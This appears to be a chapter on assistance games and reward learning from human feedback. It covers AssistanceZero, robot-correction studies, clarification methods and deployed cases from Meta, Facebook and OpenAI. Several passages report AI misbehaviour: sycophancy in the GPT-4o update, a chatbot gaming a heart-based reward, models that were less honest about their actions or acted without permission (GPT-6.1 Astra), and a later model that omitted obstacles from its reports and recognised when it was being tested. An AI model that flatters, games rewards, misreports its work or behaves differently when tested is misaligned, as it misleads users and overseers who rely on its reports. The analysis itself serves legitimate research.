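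The tree search uses the same calculation for imagined moves. It picks a promising action for the assistant, draws a reply from the predicted human moves, and works out the new state of the grid. It then scores the pair of moves by their average reward over the possible plans:

expected reward = Σθ P(θ | h′) · R(s, aH, aR; θ)

Here h′ is the history including the imagined moves. The sum covers an enormous number of plans, but each move changes at most one block, so the program needs only the probabilities for the positions involved. The network then estimates the goal again from h′, and the search continues. The plan therefore accounts for what the assistant would learn from the human's future moves.

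Laidlaw and colleagues tested each assistant with a simulated human on 1,000 houses drawn from a set that they had kept out of training:

| Assistant | House completed | Blocks the human placed or broke | Share of the house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| Standard PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| Best PPO variant | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

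AssistanceZero did just as well in the test without tree search, when the policy output alone determined every move. The search mattered during training, when it supplied the choices that the policy output learned to copy.

### Which model of a person to train with

Training an assistant takes many more games than people have time to play, so most of its training has to use a simulated human. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models of human players with recordings of five people, who played 18 games in total, nine alone and nine with an experienced player as their assistant.

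Two of the models had learned to maximise the reward, one using PPO and the other AlphaZero. Three others imitated the recorded players. The last three used a method called piKL, in which an imitation model suggests likely moves and a tree search then favours the ones that earn more reward. The table shows how the models did when building alone. For imitation and piKL, it lists the models that learned from all 18 games. Its second column gives the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the move a person made, so lower is better.

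| Model | Prediction error | House completed after 3 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 79% | 100% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 82% | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 9% | 71% |
| piKL | 1.98 | 26% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 25% | 95% |

A model with an error of 12.23 typically assigned a probability of about 1 in 200,000 to the move a person actually made, compared with about 1 in 7 for the imitation model. The reward maximisers built far faster than people do. The reward also does little to favour one building order over another, since every correct block earns the same point, while people have habits about what to build next. Laidlaw and colleagues trained the PPO model with a bonus for randomness so that it would approximate the Boltzmann model. Its poor predictions show how badly the Boltzmann model can fit people, even when the reward function is exactly right.

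The imitation models predicted single moves well, but their small errors accumulated and they fell behind real players. The piKL models predicted almost as well and built at a human pace. Laidlaw and colleagues trained assistants with each model, then paired them with all the other models. The assistants trained with piKL generally did best and those trained with the reward maximisers did worst. This fits the theory that a wrong feedback model can mislead a learner even when the true goal is among its hypotheses.

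The chosen piKL model plans as though the assistant will do nothing, so it does not plan moves to teach the assistant about the house. AssistanceZero learns the best response it can find to this fixed partner, whereas the 2016 theorems are about the best pair of strategies.

### The study with people

Laidlaw and colleagues then recruited 16 people. Each built one house five times, once for practice and then once under each of four conditions, in varying order: alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant trained by imitation, and with an expert human player. The houses were new to the assistants. Participants saw the plan as translucent blocks in the game, and nobody told them what kind of assistant they had.

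Participants rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 on average on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for the human expert. They also placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than when building alone. Several participants were impressed by how it responded to corrections. After a player broke one or two misplaced blocks, it often removed the others, as in the example of the walls.

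The imitation-trained assistant was a weak competitor. It learned to predict moves from 10,000 simulated games with the plans removed, then learned to copy an expert assistant from only nine recorded games. AssistanceZero trained on about 8 million steps of simulated play. Laidlaw and colleagues did not compare it with full RLHF, partly because people would find it hard to judge single moves, many of which are steps to the left or right. The study therefore supports the claim that AssistanceZero helps people, but gives little evidence about whether it would beat a well-trained RLHF assistant.

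Since everyone had a fixed plan to follow, the researchers could count exactly how much work the assistant saved. But nobody could discover halfway through that they wanted a different house, or believe they wanted a house they would later dislike.

### Goals outside the training set

AssistanceZero learns slowly during training and quickly during a game. In training, it plays with the simulated human on houses whose plans are available to the training program, and compares its goal estimates with those plans. This changes the network's weights, which encode what houses usually look like and how people build them. During a game with a person, the weights stay fixed, but the network updates its memory of the game and its estimate of the plan for that house. The correction to the walls therefore changes its estimate for that house only, and it starts the next game with the same expectations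 as before.

The test houses were new, but they came from the same collection as the training houses, which people had built when asked to make any house they liked. The study therefore tests how well the estimate adapts to an unfamiliar house, but not how well it adapts to a different kind of goal, such as a bridge or a maze.

The goal output can assign any type of block to any position, so in principle it can represent a bridge. But a network trained only on houses might keep predicting an odd-looking house when the player is building a bridge. With exact Bayesian updating, evidence is guaranteed to eventually overturn a small starting probability, but the network only approximates such updating. The network also cannot represent some wishes at all. For example, a player who would enjoy building the roof herself has no way to express this, because the reward counts a correct block equally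 whoever places it.

### A robot arm that notices what it cannot explain

When none of its hypotheses fits, a machine can at least avoid learning a wrong objective. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, gave this ability to a robot arm that carries a cup and learns from people's pushes. In their example, a person pushes the arm to keep it farther from her body. The robot's objective has no term for distance from people, but it has one for distance from the table, and her push happens to lower the cup slightly. An ordinary learner infers that she wants the cup near the table and keeps it there.

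Their robot looks at how much effort the push took. It calculates the easiest push that would have produced the same change in the things it knows about, and estimates the person's reliability β as

β = k / (2 · (‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

where u is the actual push, u* is the easiest equivalent and k is 7 for an arm with seven joints. Suppose the actual push has a squared strength of 10. If the person pushed almost straight down, the easiest equivalent might have a squared strength of 9, so β is 3.5. If she pushed mostly sideways, a gentle downward push with a squared strength of 1 might have lowered the cup just as much, so β is only 0.39. Someone who wanted a lower cup would be unlikely to choose such an inefficient push.

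Bobu and colleagues used recorded pushes from 12 people to learn which values of β are typical when one of the robot's hypotheses explains a push and which are typical when none does. The robot uses these values to estimate the probability that at least one of its hypotheses explains a new push. The lower this probability is, the less the robot changes its objective, and it hardly changes it at all when the probability is close to zero.

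*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) compares a cautious robot with an ordinary learner in a study with 12 participants, who corrected either the height or the angle of a cup. When the robots could represent the feature being corrected, the two methods did equally well. When they could not, the cautious robot ended up significantly closer to the behaviour people were supposed to teach, and participants noticed less unintended learning. But participants did not find it significantly better at completing the task or understanding what they wanted, which is unsurprising, since it still had no way to represent the missing feature.

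If the robot ignores a push, the person may have to repeat it. When the simulated robot in "Should Robots be Obedient?" detected missing features, it instead followed every order. For tasks that people and robots do together, the 2020 paper suggests that the robot could stop and ask for clarification.

The check can also miss a gap in the hypothesis space. The 2020 paper extended the method to full demonstrations. Its 12 participants were asked to guide the arm while keeping the cup away from their bodies, an objective missing from the robot's hypothesis space. In one layout, some of their routes also kept the cup away from a laptop, which was an objective the robot could represent. From one such route, the robot inferred with high confidence that the person was protecting the laptop. The chess coach made the same kind of mistake when it mistook a teacher's interest in enjoyment for an interest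 in instruction. Bobu and colleagues expect this to happen more often as hypothesis spaces grow, since a larger space is more likely to contain a plausible explanation for any single action. The robot would then need many varied demonstrations to detect that no hypothesis explained them all.

The opposite error occurred when people tried to keep the cup close to the table. The robot expected them to lower it at once, but most lowered it gradually, so a single demonstration looked unreliable even though the robot's hypotheses included the right one. Combining all 12 demonstrations gave the right answer.

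AssistanceZero has no comparable check, although its predictions of human actions could be used to build one. If a player's moves kept receiving much lower probabilities than usual, the assistant could treat this as evidence that its expectations about houses did not apply, and build less until it had more information.

### Assistants that use language

Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that assistance games could also replace RLHF for training language models. The actions would be chat messages, and the hidden goal would be a written description of a task. One language model would play the user, and another would judge whether the assistant completed the task. In a coding version, the goal could be a set of tests, some hidden even from the user. The assistant would then have a reason to fix bugs the user hadn't noticed, whereas training on the user's approval would reward it only for hiding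 them.

What a person wants often changes during a conversation, while a list of tests stays fixed. Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, therefore extended assistance games to goals that can appear, change and disappear. In their example, a shopper asks for cake ingredients, then decides on a vanilla cake for 12 people, and later rules out dairy. Their method, GOOD, uses a language model to propose sets of goals after each round of conversation, remove unlikely ones and rank the rest. In one version, the model compares the sets in pairs, and the program uses each set's wins and losses as evidence of how likely it is. The researchers do not claim that the method converges.

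In one of their tests, ranking hypotheses was easier than coming up with the right one. They gave the system 30 multiple-choice questions and asked it to identify the correct answer as if it were a user's goal. When the candidates included the correct answer, pairwise ranking found it every time. When a language model had to generate the candidates from the question alone, accuracy fell to 33%, about the same as for simpler methods.

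The problem of influence also arises again when goals change. Ma and colleagues define the reward as the number of current goals that the assistant has satisfied, and allow the assistant's actions to affect which goals come next. An assistant that planned far enough ahead could therefore increase its reward by steering the shopper towards things that were easy to find. GOOD does not plan in this way, so their experiments do not test for such steering.

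A language assistant can also ask what the user wants. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) scores a question by how far the answer shifts the agent's beliefs towards the user's true goal. But an answer can be informative without affecting what the assistant should do. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates how much an answer would improve the result. Its system, REVOIR, lists several things the user might mean and simulates the user's answer to a question. It asks the question only if the expected improvement is worth the user's trouble.

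Suppose an assistant is 70% sure what a user means, a correct result is worth 1, and having to answer a question reduces that value by 0.1. Asking is worth 0.9 and acting at once is worth 0.7, so the assistant should ask. But if the user can correct a wrong result, which also reduces the value by 0.1, acting at once is worth 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.97 and is better than asking. This holds only if the mistake itself does no harm, so an assistant that might delete the wrong files should still ask.

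In a test with simulated users, REVOIR was the only method that needed fewer questions and corrections in total when users could correct its answers. In a simulated kitchen, where users had unstated preferences such as non-dairy milk, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of these preferences when given examples from other users. A model trained specifically to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions.

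Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also found that ordinary reasoning models tended to ask for less clarification when set to a higher reasoning effort. The models seemed to use the extra reasoning to improve their answers rather than to check whether they had understood the request. REVOIR, like the chess coach in the first example, looks only one question ahead, so it can miss the value of asking two.

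Nguyen-Hien and colleagues leave tests with real users to future work. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) show why such tests matter in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. They trained copies of a small language model as assistants, changing only the simulated user, whose goal was hidden from the assistant. One simulated user was a language model told to play a person, and another had learned from real people's messages to chatbots. Then 283 people each worked on a piece of writing with two of the assistants side by side, choosing the better response at every turn.

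The assistant trained with the role-playing model won 51% of its comparisons with the untrained original, which is no better than chance. The assistant trained with the more realistic simulated user won 58% against the original and 57% against the one trained with the role-playing model. As in *Minecraft*, the assistant helped people more when it had trained with a partner that behaved more like a person. Before the study, the assistant trained with the role-playing model had looked successful because its score with that model had risen from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100. With the more realistic user it scored 72.9, while the assistant trained with that user scored 82.5. Using a larger language model as the role-player brought no significant gain, but using a larger model trained on real messages did.

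Suh and colleagues point out that a simulated user must stay realistic as the assistant changes, and that a model fitted to old conversations may not predict how people would react to new behaviour. The risk seems greater if the simulated user also provides the reward, because an assistant can then raise its reward by misleading that user. Laidlaw and colleagues hoped to prevent this by giving a separate judge the description of the task. However, *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) reports that assistants rewarded by the simulated user met more of the requirements on a set of checklists than those trained with a separate judge, and needed much less computation.

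## What deployed systems show

After every game, the chess coach revises its estimate of what the teacher wants. Companies that offer AI systems to the public mostly revise the objective between versions instead. They collect feedback on one version, fit new reward models to that feedback, train the next version against them and decide whether to release the result. One practical reason for working in batches, given in *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024), is that updating a large language model is expensive. Employees also do much of the reward modeller's work themselves, choosing which kinds of feedback count towards the reward, how much weight each gets and when to change the mix.

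Public evidence about these loops is limited to a few cases, usually ones that a company chose to describe. Companies run A/B tests, which give a new model to a random group of users and compare it with the old one, but these tests measure ratings and usage. Nobody can score a public chatbot on the intended objective the way Wolf and colleagues scored their policies with a gold model. The corrections also lack a control group. OpenAI withdrew a faulty update from all users in 2025, for instance, so nobody knows what further feedback would have done to that model.

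### Weekly updates with paid judges

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes an early version of the loop, in which each round took about a week. Paid workers talked to Anthropic's language models and picked the more helpful of two responses at each step. The researchers used these choices to update the reward models and the policy, then gave the workers the new policy to talk to. The workers preferred the resulting models to ones trained on a fixed set of comparisons. The new conversations also contained more responses that the reward models scored very highly, and reward models need such examples to learn to distinguish excellent responses from good ones.

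To give feedback about harm, the workers tried to provoke harmful responses and picked the more harmful of each pair, so the conversations got worse as they went on. Bai and colleagues suspected this was a poor way to teach good behaviour.

They also checked for overoptimisation by splitting a set of comparisons in half and fitting a reward model to each half. One model was used to train the policy and the other only to score it. Their scores were close until the policy had trained on about 150,000 samples, after which the model used for training gave higher scores than the other. This method can expose errors peculiar to one half of the data, but not a preference present in both halves, such as a liking for flattery.

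### Learning from the public

Users of a product can supply far more feedback than paid workers, but their feedback is harder to interpret. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta developed 15 versions of the model behind its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger between January 2024 and September 2025. Meta trained new reward models for each version. Nie and colleagues tried to make each update large enough to improve the model but small enough to avoid overfitting, much as the proof about speed-limited revision requires.

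Meta tested eight of these versions on the public for seven days each, and seven increased engagement. The largest gains were 8.8% in what Meta calls engagement breadth and 19.4% in engagement depth. If Meta wants engagement, the loop worked. But Nie and colleagues describe the characters as a source of entertainment, social connection and well-being, and a week of usage figures cannot show whether anyone's well-being improved.

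Nie and colleagues relied mainly on rankings by trained annotators because signals from users stayed noisy even after heavy filtering. They kept only two user signals, a thumbs-up and whether the user continued the conversation within ten minutes, and used them only to select training examples.

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, put users' reactions directly into the reward for another Meta chatbot. Users could attach a heart to a response, and did so for about one in a thousand. Han and colleagues trained a reward model to predict these hearts and combined it with reward models for helpfulness and safety. In a live test of three versions of the chatbot, giving the predicted hearts a weight of 0.1 raised the rate of real hearts by 9.7%, and a weight of 0.3 raised it by 28%. The chatbot's helpfulness score fell at both weights, and fell further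 at the higher one.

The heart predictor had seemed very reliable because, across ten earlier models, its average score correlated at 0.95 with changes in the rate of real hearts. However, none of those models had been trained directly to earn hearts. Models that optimised too hard for hearts began to repeat closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" Users often leave a heart when they end a friendly conversation, so a chatbot can collect hearts by saying goodbye. A test that counts hearts would record this as an improvement. Han and colleagues also read the responses and found that the tone had become more "bubbly".

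### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had a more serious problem with user feedback in April 2025, when about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. An update to GPT-4o, one of ChatGPT's models, made the chatbot sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its model updates with several weighted reward signals. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how memory and newer data were used. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

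An existing signal can lose influence in this way even if nobody changes it. Suppose a frank answer scores 6 on the primary signal and 4 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 5 and 8. If the primary signal has a weight of 1 and approval has a weight of 0.2, the frank answer has the higher total, 6.8 to 6.6. Raising the weight on approval to 0.3 puts the flattering answer ahead, 7.4 to 7.2. These numbers are invented, since neither of OpenAI's two accounts of the episode gives the real weights.

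OpenAI's two accounts differ in emphasis. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. The second, published three days later, gave an early assessment in which the use of ratings was one of several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. Neither reports an experiment that separates the effects of the changes.

OpenAI had checked the update in four ways before releasing it:

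| Check | What happened |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of skills and behaviour | Results generally looked good, but no release test measured sycophancy |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy |
| Safety tests | These looked mostly for direct harm by malicious users |
| A/B test with a small group of users | The users seemed to like the new model |

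OpenAI had to weigh favourable numbers against the unease of a few experts, and it went ahead with the release.

Two steps of the loop failed. The first was turning feedback into reward. A thumbs-up may show only that someone enjoyed an answer, but the new signal rewarded the model as though the answer had helped. The second was the decision to release, which relied on whether users liked the model, a test that is unlikely to catch a model that has learned to win approval.

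The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. OpenAI's staff monitored usage, internal signals and user feedback, and by Sunday they could see that the new version was not behaving as they had intended. That night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. People therefore corrected the error from outside the training loop. Another round of training on the same ratings might have made the flattery worse.

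Afterwards, OpenAI began adding tests for sycophancy to its release process. It promised to block releases over behaviour or personality problems, even when the A/B results looked good and the only evidence of a problem was testers' judgement. It also said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* reports significant advances in minimising sycophancy, but the system it describes still learns from users' reactions. A router chooses which model answers each request, and it trains continuously on which responses users prefer, when they switch models and how often answers are correct. This is closer to the chess coach's constant updating than to a release every few months, although the router learns only which model to use.

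### Goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a mistake that was much less harmful than the sycophantic update but lasted longer. The word "goblin" appeared in ChatGPT's responses 175% more often after GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025. OpenAI noticed the increase but did not find it especially alarming. With GPT-5.4, the overuse became more obvious, and staff looked for the cause.

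Users could choose a "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT, which produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of mentions of "goblin". Its rate of mentions per response was about 78 times that of the rest of ChatGPT. OpenAI compared how the Nerdy personality's reward signal scored responses to the same tasks with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". Responses with these words tended to score higher in 76.2% of the datasets.

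This reward applied only when the model was using the Nerdy personality, but mentions of goblins increased in its other responses at nearly the same relative rate. Some of the model's responses later became training examples, which probably spread the habit further. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data. However, GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it used the words even more often than GPT-5.4. OpenAI had to add an instruction to Codex, its coding agent, to suppress the words.

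Staff could trace this error because a word is easy to count. A slight increase in flattery, or in unjustified confidence, would be much harder to measure.

### Facebook's reaction weights

The planner in a social media feed is a ranking algorithm, which shows people the posts with the highest scores. Facebook's engineers set the weights in these scores and revised them over several years. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021, *Washington Post*) reports that in 2017 the algorithm began counting each emoji reaction, including the angry one, as five likes.

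The higher weight covered "love", "haha", "wow" and "sad" as well as "angry", and Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* criticised the *Post* for focusing on anger. A commentary from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, defended the idea of weighting these reactions above likes, arguing that people use them less often and may mean more by them. It also noted that people chose "love" 25 to 30 times as often as "angry", so "love" did far more to promote posts overall. But posts that mainly made people angry still received five points for each angry reaction.

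The mistake was in the feedback model, which treated a strong reaction as a sign that people wanted more of the same. When a user asked for a "dislike" button, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, publicly suggested the angry emoji, which would have promoted the posts that users disliked.

One Facebook employee warned early on that the weights could favour controversial posts over agreeable ones and let in more spam and clickbait, according to The Week's *Facebook reportedly gave the angry emoji 5 times as much weight*. In November 2019 an internal study found that "angry", "haha" and "wow" reactions were more frequent on misinformation and low-quality news about civic issues, and on health misinformation, than on other posts about those subjects. By October 2021, Facebook had cut the weight of "angry" to zero, so the reaction no longer promoted a post but didn't count against it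 either.

OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic update within days, while Facebook took years to reduce the weight on anger reactions to zero, even though its employees had identified the problem at the start. More feedback would not have removed this delay, because managers still had to decide that the objective was wrong. The Hill's *Facebook formula gave anger five times weight of likes, documents show* describes intense debate about anger inside the company and reports that executives appeared to take employees' concerns into account only sometimes. The public learned of the debate because Frances Haugen, a former employee, gave internal documents to Congress and the US Securities and Exchange Commission.

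### The model that OpenAI did not release

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due out in October and was better than earlier models at completing difficult tasks without human help. Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, a syndicated *Wall Street Journal* report, says that the model did worse than its predecessor in two areas of OpenAI's alignment tests. It was less honest about which actions it had taken. It also continued with tasks without asking for permission, and sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe.

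Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within its permitted scope and keeping it from giving up on difficult tasks. GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on what OpenAI calls "laziness", but fell short of the company's standard in other respects. Neither this account nor OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which confirms that the company held the model back, explains why it fell short. The cause may have been the reward, the training data or something else, so the case is evidence about OpenAI's check of the model, not about how the model learned its objective.

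In the GPT-4o case, user approval was part of both the reward and the argument for release. With GPT-6.1 Astra, poor results on separate tests were enough to stop the release, however well the model did its tasks.

The next Astra model, GPT-6.2, came out in November. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that it did about as well on most alignment tests as GPT-6 Astra, the last version released. It was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, which is similar to one of the faults that had stopped the release of GPT-6.1. It also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, a good result may not show how it will behave after release.
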